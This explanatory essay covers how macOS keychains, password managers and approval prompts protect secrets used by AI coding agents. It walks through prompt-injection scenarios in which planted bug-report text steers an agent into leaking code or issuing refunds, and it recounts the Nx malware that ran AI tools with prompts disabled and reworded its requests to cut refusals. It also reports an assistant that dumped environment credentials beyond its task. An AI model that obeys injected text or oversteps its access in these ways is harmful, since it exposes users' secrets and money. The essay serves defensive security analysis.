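Apple brought the data protection keychain to the Mac in OS X 10.9, along with iCloud Keychain, which copies passwords between a person's devices. Each user has exactly one data protection keychain. Xing and colleagues carried out their attacks on the next version of OS X, which already included it.

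Apple's second keychain design encrypts each item with two AES-256-GCM keys. A metadata key, shared by the whole table of items, encrypts the attributes, and a separate key for each item encrypts its secret. The Secure Enclave protects the metadata key, but the main processor keeps a copy so that searches are fast. Decrypting a secret always involves the Secure Enclave. Apple cautions that its operating systems enforce the keychain's guarantees in different ways, and that macOS does not directly use Data Protection, the iPhone's file encryption system, to enforce them.

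#### Access groups

Each item belongs to an access group instead of having an access list. A program's entitlements name the groups it may use, and securityd checks those entitlements when the program makes a request. A developer can't claim another company's group, because each group name begins with a prefix that Apple assigned to one developer, and the program must come with a provisioning profile, a file that authorizes its entitlements.

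So only programs from the same developer can share an item. If the shop's accounting program kept the payments key in its own group, a coding agent from another company could not read it. The Mac would not ask the shop's developer whether to make an exception, so she could not click Always Allow by mistake. She also could not give the agent access when she wanted to.

This reduces flexibility. Xing and colleagues noted that Safari could use website passwords that Chrome had stored, because the older keychain's lists can include programs from different companies. They thought the iPhone could do without this because its apps were simple and rarely needed to work together, but agents often need to work with other companies' software. An agent could not use a GitHub token that GitHub's own program had put in its access group, so the developer would have to give the agent a separate token. That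 takes more work, but she could then give the agent's token a narrower scope.

#### Protection classes

A protection class determines when an item is available. On an iPhone, an item in the "when unlocked" class is available only while the phone is unlocked. An item in the "after first unlock" class becomes available when the owner first unlocks the phone after a restart, and stays available when she locks it again. Apple puts Safari passwords in the stricter class. It puts mail accounts and Wi-Fi passwords in the looser one because the phone uses them while it is locked.

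An app can also tie an item to one device, so that a copy restored from a backup to another device is useless. If the app requires the device to have a passcode, the item becomes unreadable when the owner removes the passcode.

The older keychain locks and unlocks all its items together, whereas protection classes set the rule for each item. This would suit agents well, since a key for reading error logs could stay available overnight while the payments key did not. The difference may be smaller on a Mac, where access to encrypted files depends on whether the user is logged in, not whether the screen is locked. An agent may therefore still have access to a "when unlocked" item after the developer locks her screen.

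#### Checks for the user's presence

An item can also require the user to prove she is there, with Touch ID, Face ID or her password, before the system releases the secret. Apple calls these conditions access control lists too, but they set requirements for the person instead of listing programs. The Secure Enclave evaluates them, so malware can't satisfy them by faking a dialog or a mouse click. An app can also make an item unavailable if the enrolled fingerprints have changed since the app saved it, so a thief can't unlock the item by adding his own.

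With this option, the shop's agent could have its own payments key but would need the developer's fingerprint to retrieve it. The fingerprint is needed only to release the key, so once the agent runtime has the key in memory, it can issue as many refunds as the payments company allows.

The two keychains compare as follows:

| | File-based keychain | Data protection keychain |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Mac OS, in the 1990s | iPhone; on the Mac since OS X 10.9 |
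| Who can read an item | Programs on its access list | Programs in its access group |
| Request from any other program | The Mac can ask the user | The Mac refuses |
| Sharing between developers | Yes | No |
| Attributes | Partly unencrypted | Encrypted |
| Touch ID check on an item | No | Yes |
| Background daemons | Yes | No |
| Command-line tools | Yes | Only with app-like packaging |

### Which attacks access groups would stop

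Access groups prevent the attack that Xing and colleagues found. A malicious program can't create an item in another developer's group and wait for a password to be saved in it, because it has no entitlement to that group. The researchers confirmed that the iPhone's keychain didn't have the problem.

They also make stolen passwords less useful. Malware that has tricked a user into typing her login password still lacks the entitlement to read another developer's items. For this reason, the Eclectic Light Company considers the fake dialog most effective against the login keychain. Pressuring the user to approve a keychain request, as ClickLock does, would also fail because there is no request to approve. A stolen password can still be useful, however. The Eclectic Light Company warns that a thief may go after an old device that shares the same iCloud keychain and has weaker protection, and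 recommends removing such devices from the account.

A flaw like KeySteal is harder to rule out. Henze's talk did not cover iCloud Keychain, so his work did not test the newer design. But access groups also require securityd to identify the program making the request. If securityd misidentified a malicious program as one with the right entitlement, it would release the item.

Nakagawa's attack recovered the master key of the login keychain. The data protection keychain is better protected against that theft because decrypting a secret requires the Secure Enclave. But a program that has received a secret holds it in its own memory. The gcore flaw exposed the memory of every process, so an attacker could have looked for the payments key there.

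Access groups don't protect secrets from an attacker who takes over the whole device. MITRE ATT&CK's *Credentials from Password Store*, part of a public catalogue of attack methods, records that the attackers behind a spyware campaign called Operation Triangulation copied the keychains of the phones they compromised. Access groups also don't protect a secret that one program is sending to another, because keychain rules don't apply to the transfer. Xing and colleagues intercepted a Facebook token that the iPhone's Facebook app was sending to Pinterest, and on the Mac they captured passwords that a browser extension was sending to the password manager 1Password.

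Neither access lists nor access groups stop prompt injection, because the agent requesting the key is the program entitled to it.

### Why agents tend to use the older keychain

Apple recommends the data protection keychain for new software. Its technical note TN3137 also sets out two restrictions that exclude many agents.

The data protection keychain is available only in a user's login session, so a daemon, a background program that the system runs outside any user's session, has to use a file-based keychain. If the shop's developer ran an agent as a daemon to watch for failed orders overnight, the agent would use the System keychain by default. Only the administrator account "root" can read the file that holds that keychain's unlocking key, but an agent that runs as root can read it too.

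The other restriction is that the provisioning profile required for access groups has to sit inside a folder structure like that of a Mac app. Ordinary apps already have this structure, but command-line tools, including many coding agents, are usually just a program file. Apple explains how to wrap such a tool in a dummy app, which makes it work, but still only within a login session.

Even a packaged tool uses the older, file-based keychain unless its code specifies the newer one. The `security` command, which a script or an agent can run without special packaging, also works mainly with file-based keychains. A user can test an app by saving a new password in it and checking whether the password appears in the Mac's password settings. If it doesn't, the app may have saved it in the login keychain, which is file-based.

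An agent maker that does the packaging work gains some protection from the programs the agent starts. A separate script does not inherit the agent's access groups, so it can't read the agent's items directly. But macOS decides access by the entitlements of the main program, so if the agent can read the payments key, every plug-in running inside its process can too.

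## Coding agents that ask for keys on a developer's computer

A coding agent uses two sets of credentials on a developer's computer. One is its own login, which gives it access to the model and identifies the account to bill. The other is whatever the developer keeps there for GitHub, payments, email and other services. The agent's maker decides where to store the login, and several of the main coding agents keep it in a plain file at least some of the time.

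### Where the tools keep their own logins

Claude Code stores its login in the keychain on a Mac. On Linux and Windows it uses a plain file, `.credentials.json`, in the user's home folder, according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. On Linux the file has mode 0600, so only the owner's account can read or change it. On Windows it follows the access rules of the user's profile folder, which have much the same effect by default.

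Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stores its login in a plain file on all three systems unless the user changes a setting. The *Codex Manual* lists three options. The default, `file`, writes the login to `auth.json`. The `keyring` option uses the operating system's credential store, and `auto` uses that store if it can and the file if it can't. For logins to remote MCP servers, the default is `auto`. On a Mac with the standard settings, Codex can therefore keep the token for an outside tool in the keychain and the token for the user's own OpenAI account in a text file.

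Agents often use GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, to open pull requests. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, the tool saves its token in the system's credential store, or in a plain text file if it finds no store or has trouble using it.

| Tool | macOS | Linux | Windows | No working keychain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Keychain | Plain file | Plain file | Plain file |
| Codex, default setting | Plain file | Plain file | Plain file | Plain file |
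| Codex, `auto` setting | Keychain | System store | System store | Plain file |
| `gh` | Keychain | System store | System store | Plain file |

The last column matters because agents often run where there is no usable keychain, such as in a container or over a remote connection. If a developer connects to her Mac through SSH while its keychain is locked, Claude Code can't save the login there and writes it to a file instead. Moving the login back into the keychain later takes separate steps, so she may believe her token is in the keychain when it is actually in a file. With `gh`, she can check where the token is by running the status command.

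A tool can also fail instead of falling back. If Claude Code tries to create an API key while the keychain is locked, the login fails until the keychain works again. The smaller tool vix, which can log in to Codex accounts, stores credentials only in the system keychain and reports an error if it can't find one. This is safer, but it means users can't log in on many servers.

For some unattended jobs, OpenAI advises moving a login out of the keychain. *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)*, its guide to running Codex on automated build servers, recommends API keys for most jobs. If a user needs Codex to run under her own account, the guide tells her to switch from the keyring to a file, log in on a trusted machine, and copy the file to the server. It warns her to treat the file like a password. Codex renews the login after about eight days and writes the new tokens to the same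 file, so each server needs its own copy.

The 0600 setting stops other users' accounts from reading the file, but not the owner's other programs. IronClaw, a personal AI assistant, can read Codex's `auth.json` and use the login there instead of running its own login process. The user has to turn this on, but malware running under her account could read the file the same way. Such a file may also contain more than one login. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that on Linux, Claude Code's credentials file also held access tokens for remote MCP servers, including one from Cloudflare.

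### Which program the keychain sees

In October 2025, OpenAI let users choose where Codex stores MCP logins. According to a code comment in OpenAI's *[MCP] Add the ability to explicitly specify a credentials store*, only Codex can read a credential in the keyring unless the user grants another program access, but any program running as the same user can read the file.

This is a fair description of a Mac keychain item that lists only Codex. It fits Linux and Windows less well, because their credential stores usually don't ask the user about each program. Once the store is unlocked, any program the user runs can generally read from it.

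Even on a Mac, the protection depends on Codex having a stable identity. The message accompanying the change recommends the file option for people who build Codex themselves. Their builds had no permanent signature, so the Mac would have treated each one as a new program and asked for keychain access again. The message is preserved in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of the Codex code.

The protection also depends on Codex, or any other tool, contacting the keychain directly. On a Mac, Zalando's *go-keyring*, a library for Go programs, instead runs Apple's `security` command, which contacts the keychain for it. The keychain therefore treats `security` as the requesting program, whichever tool started the request.

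This weakens the access list considerably, because `security` creates the item and is therefore the only program on its list. Anything else the developer runs, including her agent, can also run `security` and read the item without a prompt.

### The bug report again

Suppose the shop's developer keeps all three credentials in her login keychain. The `gh` tool saved the GitHub token when she logged in, she saved the payments key herself with a `security` command, and her mail program saved the email token.

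A developer asks her coding agent to fix a checkout bug. It reads the bug report, changes the code and runs `gh` to open a pull request. The keychain is unlocked and recognises the program requesting the token, so it releases the token without a prompt. `gh` then sends the request to GitHub with the token, which the agent never sees.

Now suppose the stranger's paragraph tells the agent to publish some of her private code in a comment on the bug report. The agent runs `gh` again, and the keychain makes the same decision as before:

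```
decision = f(item, operation, requesting program, locked or unlocked)
```

For both requests, the item is the GitHub token, the operation is decryption, the program is the same, and the keychain is unlocked. A rule based only on these four facts must treat both requests alike. The developer could remove the program from the token's list, but then she would also get a prompt for the pull request she wanted.

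The payments key is more exposed. If the stranger requests a refund in the text, the agent can run `security` to fetch the key. The keychain releases it without a prompt because `security` created the item. The command prints the key as text, and the runtime adds the output to the model's context. The agent now has a copy of the payments key, even though the developer never put the agent on that key's list.

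A more detailed identity check would solve part of this. The keychain could check which program started `gh` or `security`, and so distinguish a command the developer typed from one the agent ran. Ganesan proposes a similar check for a separate program that holds an agent's keys. That program would sign requests only for processes it had launched, which it would identify by their parent processes and, where possible, their code signatures. This should keep out most other software on the same machine. But Ganesan accepts that text planted by a stranger could still make the agent misuse any service it is allowed to use. The agent has the same signature and parent process whether it is following the developer's request or the stranger's.

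The agent runtime can't reliably provide the missing information either. It can track which documents the model has read, but not which sentence led to a particular tool call. Once the bug report is in the context, it could influence anything the agent does. Bouras and colleagues' system avoids this problem by setting the agent's permissions before the agent reads the report.

### What the list still achieves

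The access list still protects a key from software that has no reason to use it, such as the unknown program that asked for the mail password.

The list can also limit which keys the agent reaches. The developer could have her accounting program create the payments key's item, so that the list names only that program. macOS would then prompt her if an agent asked for the key, directly or through `security`. If a refund request hidden in a bug report led the agent to ask for it, she would at least have to approve the access, and she would have good reason to be suspicious because she had only asked for a bug fix.

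This works only if the agent can't operate the accounting program. If that program accepts a typed command for issuing refunds, the agent can run it, just as it runs `gh`. The accounting program is on the list, so the keychain gives it the key and it issues the refund. The accounting program is then the confused deputy, and the agent doesn't have to request anything from the keychain.

So the developer has to consider what each listed program will do when another program runs it, as well as whether she trusts the program. A tool like `gh` is designed to do whatever the user's scripts tell it to, so listing it gives the agent nearly everything the token permits. When a user supplies her own token of GitHub's older type, `gh` requires at least the `repo` scope, which covers all the repositories she can use.

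### The case for the keychain over a plain file

The keychain is still a better place for these credentials than a plain file. A plain file has no encryption of its own, so anyone who gets a readable copy has the token. A thief who copies a locked keychain file needs the password to unlock it.

A file is also easy to copy by accident into a backup, a shared folder, or a repository. OpenAI tells Codex users not to commit `auth.json` to a repository, paste it into support tickets or share it in chat. People who keep the login in the keychain have no such file to share. For people who can't log in through a browser on a remote machine, OpenAI's manual includes commands for copying the file to that machine or into a container, but a thief can copy it just as easily.

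Much malware searches the disk for files with familiar names. It will find `auth.json` in the same place on almost every computer that uses Codex's default setting, but it won't find a token stored only in the keychain. Malware can also be written to query the keychain, but on a Mac the user may then see a prompt.

Other programs do read agents' logins from the keychain. The documentation for *Module credentials*, part of a third-party library, describes how the module fetches Claude Code's login from the Mac keychain and from the plain file on Linux. The access token lasts eight hours, according to the documentation, but the same entry also holds a refresh token, which Claude Code uses to get new access tokens. A thief who copied the whole entry could probably keep using the account for much longer.

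The keychain can also keep keys out of configuration files. Claude Code has a setting called `apiKeyHelper`, which names a script that returns an API key, and Codex has a similar option for a command that prints a token. The script could fetch the key from the keychain when the agent needs it, so the settings file contains only the script's location. The key then doesn't leak if the settings file does, but the agent can usually still get the key by running the script.

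### Copies outside the keychain

These benefits apply only to the copy of a key in the keychain. Agents make other copies as they work, and some end up on public websites.

One source of copies is Claude Code's "don't ask again" option, which saves commands the user has approved to a settings file. If an approved command contains a password, the password is saved too. The file is in the project's folder, and developers sometimes publish it with their code. The security company Apiiro searched public repositories for such files. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in local settings files and another 1,160 in older versions of repositories, shared settings files and saved transcripts of conversations with agents. Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026) gives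 a higher total for the same investigation, 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories. The secrets included database passwords, API keys and SSH credentials.

In the shop, this could happen even with a key the developer stored correctly. Suppose the agent fetches the payments key from the keychain and puts it in a test command, which she then approves permanently. The keychain still has its encrypted copy, but the project folder now has a readable one.

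An agent can also expose secrets without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'I leaked secrets'* that in November 2026, a coding assistant doing a routine code review couldn't find its configuration file. It read all the variables on the computer instead and leaked live credentials, including passwords for production systems and tokens for a human resources system. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. The article's tags name AI Scout, from the security company NordLayer, so the story may come from a company that sells protection against such leaks.

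The assistant listed every variable without anyone tricking it. A person looking for one missing setting might do the same, but she would be less likely to paste the whole list into a document, whereas an agent's tool output goes into its context automatically. A keychain would have helped if the passwords had been stored there instead of in variables, because the assistant would have had to request each one separately. It would not have helped if a script had already copied them from the keychain into variables at the start of the session, which is a common way to deliver secrets to programs.

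Agent makers can reduce this risk by filtering the environment variables they pass to commands. By default, Codex withholds variables whose names contain "KEY", "SECRET" or "TOKEN", such as `PAYMENTS_API_KEY`. This filter misses `DATABASE_URL`, a variable in which many programs store a database address together with its password. A developer can add her own exclusions, or start from an empty list and allow only the variables the task needs. Codex also has a trial feature that blocks the agent from reading particular files, such as those that hold environment settings.

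MCP servers add another set of copies of keys. The Astrix survey, which found widespread reliance on static keys, covered 5,205 open-source servers, according to Ganesan. It examined how the servers' code is written to receive credentials, not where users keep them. In Codex's configuration file, for example, a user can avoid writing out an MCP server's API key by naming an environment variable that contains it, but the key is still in the environment.

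Many people publish the key itself, as GitGuardian's count of secrets in MCP configuration files showed. Those files held a small share of the 28.65 million secrets newly leaked in 2025, a figure Ganesan cites from the same survey. Leaks of keys for AI services had risen by 81%. These figures cover only published secrets, so they leave out keys in readable files on private computers.

### The Nx attack

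In August 2025, attackers exploited those readable files through Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software, and used the victims' own AI tools to search for more. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* traces the attack to a flaw in one of the project's automated jobs on GitHub, which let the attackers steal a token for publishing Nx packages and use it to release malicious versions.

When a developer installed one of these versions, the malware collected her environment variables and her tokens for GitHub and npm, the site that distributes JavaScript packages. It then used her GitHub login to create a public repository in her account and uploaded the stolen data there. The attackers therefore didn't need their own server, but the upload only worked on machines that had `gh`.

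The count of 2,349 stolen secrets comes from GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025), which found that about half of them still worked. Its summary attributes them to 1,079 developers' systems, as Ganesan does, but its detailed analysis shows that 1,079 is the number of repositories in which GitGuardian found at least one secret. The two counts can differ because the malware could run more than once on a machine and create a repository each time. Wiz estimates that the attack publicly exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users.

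GitHub soon removed the repositories, but that didn't cancel the tokens copied into them. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later. The attackers used the tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 such repositories and found 82,901 secrets in them, 11,168 of which were valid. Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts. GitHub eventually cancelled most of the stolen tokens, leaving about 5% still working.

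The keychain seems to have done little to protect the GitHub tokens. GitGuardian found that 85% of the infected systems were Macs, where `gh` normally keeps its token in the keychain. Yet according to Wiz, every user whose secrets appeared in the first wave had lost at least a GitHub token. The malware ran under the victim's account, so it could use `gh` as freely as the victim could.

The malware also looked for Claude Code, Google's Gemini tool and Amazon's Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts turned off, asked it to list files that might contain secrets, and then uploaded those files. Having an AI tool do the search gave the attackers flexibility and might have helped them avoid security software that looks for known malicious code.

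This part of the attack worked poorly. GitGuardian found 366 systems on which the malware had tried to use an AI tool, and only 95 of the tools wrote the list. Wiz found that the AI search succeeded in less than a quarter of cases. Some tools weren't set up properly, and others searched only the Nx folder, which held nothing sensitive. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its responses. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in more than 20,000 files that the malware had uploaded. The ordinary code that copied variables and tokens caused most of the damage.

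GitGuardian describes the refusals as an accidental but valuable security control, but they are unreliable because they vary with the wording of the request. The attackers changed their instructions several times during the attack, and Wiz found that one version, which presented the search as an authorised security test, led to more refusals. With more attempts, the attackers might have found wording that led to fewer refusals.

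The attackers asked the AI tools only for a list of files, but the same method could work against a keychain. Any program running under the developer's account can start her coding agent, and the agent's signature will still be valid when the keychain checks it. If she had put the agent on the payments key's access list, malware could start the agent, tell it to fetch the key, and receive it without a prompt.

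## Asking a person to approve each use

The shop's developer can avoid a permanent grant by leaving the agent off the payments key's access list. Her Mac then prompts her each time the agent requests the key, so the key's safety depends on her answers. The keychain dialog shows the names of the program and the item, but not what the program will do with the secret. Password managers now offer prompts designed for agents, which give the user somewhat more information.

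### A request to 1Password

The password manager 1Password has an integration that lets Anthropic's Claude sign in to websites with the user's stored logins. For example, the developer could ask Claude to look up a late order on the payments company's website. The integration runs only on Macs and doesn't support passkeys.

1. She has already paired the two apps. 1Password checked Claude's code signature and publisher, then asked her to confirm with Touch ID or her account password.
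2. When Claude starts the task, 1Password issues cryptographic keys for that session. Other sessions can't use anything she approves for this one.
3. Claude reaches the sign-in page and sends a request that describes the site and may include a short reason. 1Password treats all of this as unproven. It uses the description only to find matching logins, and shows it as plain text.
4. 1Password's own desktop app displays a prompt with a suggested login. She can approve it, pick a different login, add others or refuse.
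5. If she approves, 1Password's browser extension fills in the login and submits the form, but only on a page that matches the website saved with that login. Claude stops reading the page in the meantime. If the sign-in fails, the extension clears the form before Claude looks again.

Claude learns the login's title, username and website, and whether the sign-in worked. The password never enters the model's context, which is a clear improvement on having a command print a keychain item as text.

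Her approval covers the chosen login for one session, which is a little broader than a single use. The extension keeps the login encrypted in memory until Claude finishes the task, the browser closes, or nine hours pass, whichever comes first. There is no "Always Allow" button, so she has to approve the login again in each new session.

Once Claude has signed in, however, 1Password does not control what it does on the site, and the company lists this among the risks it accepts. If a customer's note on the order page contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund, Claude can issue it without 1Password asking for approval again. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* describes it as an open question whether the approach will withstand prompt injection.

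*1Password is now a trusted access layer for OpenAI’s Codex* (Kromhout van der Meer and Menke, 2026) describes a different design, in which Codex can list and manage the names of secrets but receives no values from 1Password. 1Password gives the values to the application Codex is building through a file, without writing them to disk. But Codex writes that application's code, so if it were fooled, it could add a line that prints the values.

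### Older studies of warnings

Long before agents existed, researchers were studying whether people read such prompts. Android phones used to list an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 users and observed 25 others in a laboratory as they installed apps on their own phones. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions. Only 3% of the survey group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

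Browser warnings worked better. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People ignored between 9% and 23% of warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites. When the browser could not verify a site's identity, they ignored 33% of warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

Part of that gap may exist because Firefox remembered an exception by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. She would ignore 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite making the same choices in both.

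Chrome's users also showed signs of fatigue. They ignored the most common identity error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for the less common expired certificate, and they dismissed the common one faster. They clicked on the link to an explanation in only 1.6% of cases.

A browser shows these warnings only when it detects a possible problem. A coding agent's permission prompts are mostly for routine commands, so its users have more reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

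### How people answer coding agents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. Testing whether people notice a dangerous command requires showing them one.

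Anthropic tested how well people review approval prompts by changing one prompt partway through a coding session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check by a second model, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end.

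Developers' own accounts are only slightly more flattering. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of the practitioners surveyed said they read requests carefully. About a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

Care in other parts of the job doesn't carry over to approvals either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents gave approval without close review more often than those who didn't, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each group used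 agents.

Developers paid the most attention to requests for secrets, but 21% still often approved them without looking closely. Such requests can also be hard to recognise, because a command that fetches a payments key from the keychain is a read-only action, and nearly all of Salerno and colleagues' respondents were more willing to allow those.

### Two hundred requests in a day

A rough calculation shows what these rates could mean for the shop. It is an illustration and combines figures from different experiments. Suppose the agent makes 200 requests a day and one of them is harmful:

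```
chance of stopping it = chance the developer is asked
                        × chance she refuses
```

If the agent asks about all 200, she always sees the harmful request. If that request is equally likely to come at any point, and she refuses harmful requests at the testers' rates of 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for the other 150, she refuses 8% of them on average. Over 20 working days, about 18 of the 20 harmful requests get through.

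Now suppose software picks out the five riskiest requests and asks her only about those. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its automatic filter missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, so assume the five include the harmful request 83% of the time.

| What the agent asks about | She sees the harmful request | She refuses it | Stopped overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 100% | 8% | 8% |
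| Five riskiest, no extra attention | 83% | 8% | 7% |
| Five riskiest, attention as at the start of a session | 83% | 17% | 14% |
| Five riskiest, with the consequences spelled out | 83% | 76% | 63% |

Asking less often therefore helps only if she pays more attention to the prompts that remain. Otherwise it does slight harm, because the software doesn't show her some of the dangerous requests. The 76% in the last row comes from an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). It is probably too high for this case, because half the requests there were harmful and people had good reason to be suspicious.

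One experiment suggests that people may not pay more attention to each prompt just because they see fewer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve all 18 blocked 59.6% of those seven. People who saw only ten prompts, which a model had selected and which included all seven, blocked 53.9%. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about a day with 200 prompts.

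If the software simply blocked whatever it flagged, it would stop 83% of the harmful requests. Asking her first lowers that to 14% in the table's third row, because she approves most of what it flags. Auto mode roughly follows the blocking approach. It blocks the action and lets Claude look for another way, then goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI has a similar system for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions, 720 of which would previously have interrupted the user. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven, and Codex had to stop and ask in only three cases. They caution that testers managed to mislead the reviewer and that it doesn't guarantee security.

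### "Always Allow" for an agent

Many users avoid the prompts by approving whole classes of action in advance. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half have written a rule that allows certain commands, and most of these rules cover a program such as Python, which can run any code. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. A user who approves this routine-looking command is approving whatever the script contains.

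The keychain's "Always Allow" button makes sense for an ordinary program. When the developer clicks it for Mail, she can predict how Mail will use her password, because Mail's code determines that.

An agent's code determines much less of what it does, because its behaviour also depends on the text it reads. The agent could therefore use access she granted for an earlier task to carry out the stranger's refund request. She has in effect given a program standing access without knowing what it will be told to do next.

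Inferring permission from past approvals is also risky. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. Automatic reviewers can make this mistake too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its filter had detected the danger but treated an earlier statement from the user as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

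A standing refusal is much safer because it applies no matter what the agent reads next, but few people choose one. Yan let one group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond their request, and they blocked less overreach than either of the other two groups.

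### Changing what the prompt asks

One remedy is to ask the developer to approve the action, such as "refund £80 on order 4417", instead of the agent's use of her payments login. The software that displays the prompt then needs the details of what the agent is about to do. 1Password doesn't have them once the sign-in is complete, and the keychain doesn't have them once it has released a key. Factotum, an older program that holds keys for other programs, can also ask for confirmation, but it does so when a program uses the key. Hossain and colleagues argue that the details should come from a separate recorder, never from the agent itself, and that the system should check again if they change after the approval. Some newer schemes have the user sign the details cryptographically for this reason.

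The system could also prompt the user only for consequential actions. In OpenAI's illustration, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. Anthropic has some evidence that people think harder about larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A user may reject a plan because it is a poor solution rather than a dangerous one, but the rejection still shows that she considered it.

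Showing the destination helps when the destination reveals the harm. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 people one of four approval screens. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the harmful requests, compared with 43% when the screen also gave the exact details, including the recipient. In the shop, such a screen would show that the agent was about to post private code on a public page. Auto mode now checks for itself whether a code upload will go to a public or a private repository.

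Some harmful actions send data to a legitimate recipient. In one test case, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem. When people saw a full log of those steps and the user's original instruction, they approved 32.5% of harmful requests. With a screen that stated the combined consequence in one sentence, the figure was 24%, but the study was too small to show that the sentence worked better than the log. People using that screen also took about twice as long to decide as with the short description, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. At 33 seconds each, 200 such prompts a day would take the developer almost two hours, while five would take under three minutes.

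Grants can also expire, as 1Password's do when a session ends. This protects the developer from approvals she has forgotten, which the keychain would keep until she removed them. It doesn't help if the agent reads the stranger's text later in the same session. She should also be able to withdraw a grant before it expires. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviews 21 research designs and five commercial agents, found that most of the commercial agents let users change earlier permissions but few of the research designs do.

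An approval can last longer if it covers less. Firefox's remembered exceptions applied to one certificate on one website, and the warning returned if the certificate changed. Likewise, the developer could let the agent look up orders for as long as she likes but still require her approval for each refund. Neither the keychain nor 1Password can enforce that rule, because the same login or key allows both lookups and refunds. The payments company could enforce it by issuing a key that only allows lookups, or a program between the agent and the company could inspect each request.

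## How ssh-agent and Plan 9's factotum use keys without handing them over

Once the keychain has given a program a password, neither the access list nor the prompt can limit what the program does with its copy. Two older programs, ssh-agent (a conventional program, not an AI agent) and factotum, avoid this by keeping the secret and carrying out the part of the login that needs it for other programs. Apple's keychain does this only for private keys.

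### A login through ssh-agent

SSH is a standard way to log in to another computer over a network, and developers also use it to upload code to GitHub. The user has a private key, usually in a file on her computer, and the server has a list of the public keys it accepts for her account. She loads the private key into ssh-agent with `ssh-add`. If the file is protected by a passphrase, she types the passphrase once, and ssh-agent keeps the decrypted key in memory.

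Suppose the shop's developer has done this, and her coding agent runs a command to upload the checkout fix. The command starts `ssh`, which connects to the server. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) describes the messages between `ssh` and the server, and *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026) describes those between `ssh` and ssh-agent.

1. `ssh` connects to GitHub and the two agree on encryption keys. This also produces a session identifier, a value unique to this connection.
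2. `ssh` can ask GitHub whether it would accept a particular public key, to avoid requesting a signature for nothing.
3. `ssh` combines the session identifier with the user name, the public key and a few other details, and asks ssh-agent to sign the result.
4. ssh-agent signs it with the private key and returns only the signature.
5. `ssh` sends the signature to GitHub, which checks that it is valid and that the public key belongs to the account.

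The session identifier acts as a challenge, because only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature over it. A copied signature can't be used to log in later, since the next connection will have a different identifier. SSH also allows password logins, but then `ssh` has to send the password itself, which exposes it to both `ssh` and the server.

Programs contact ssh-agent through a socket, a connection point that looks like a file. An environment variable contains the socket's location, and every command the coding agent runs inherits the variable. If the stranger used his bug report to get the agent to post its environment variables, he could immediately use any payments key among them, but the location of a socket on the developer's laptop would be no use to him on his own machine.

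### Possession and use

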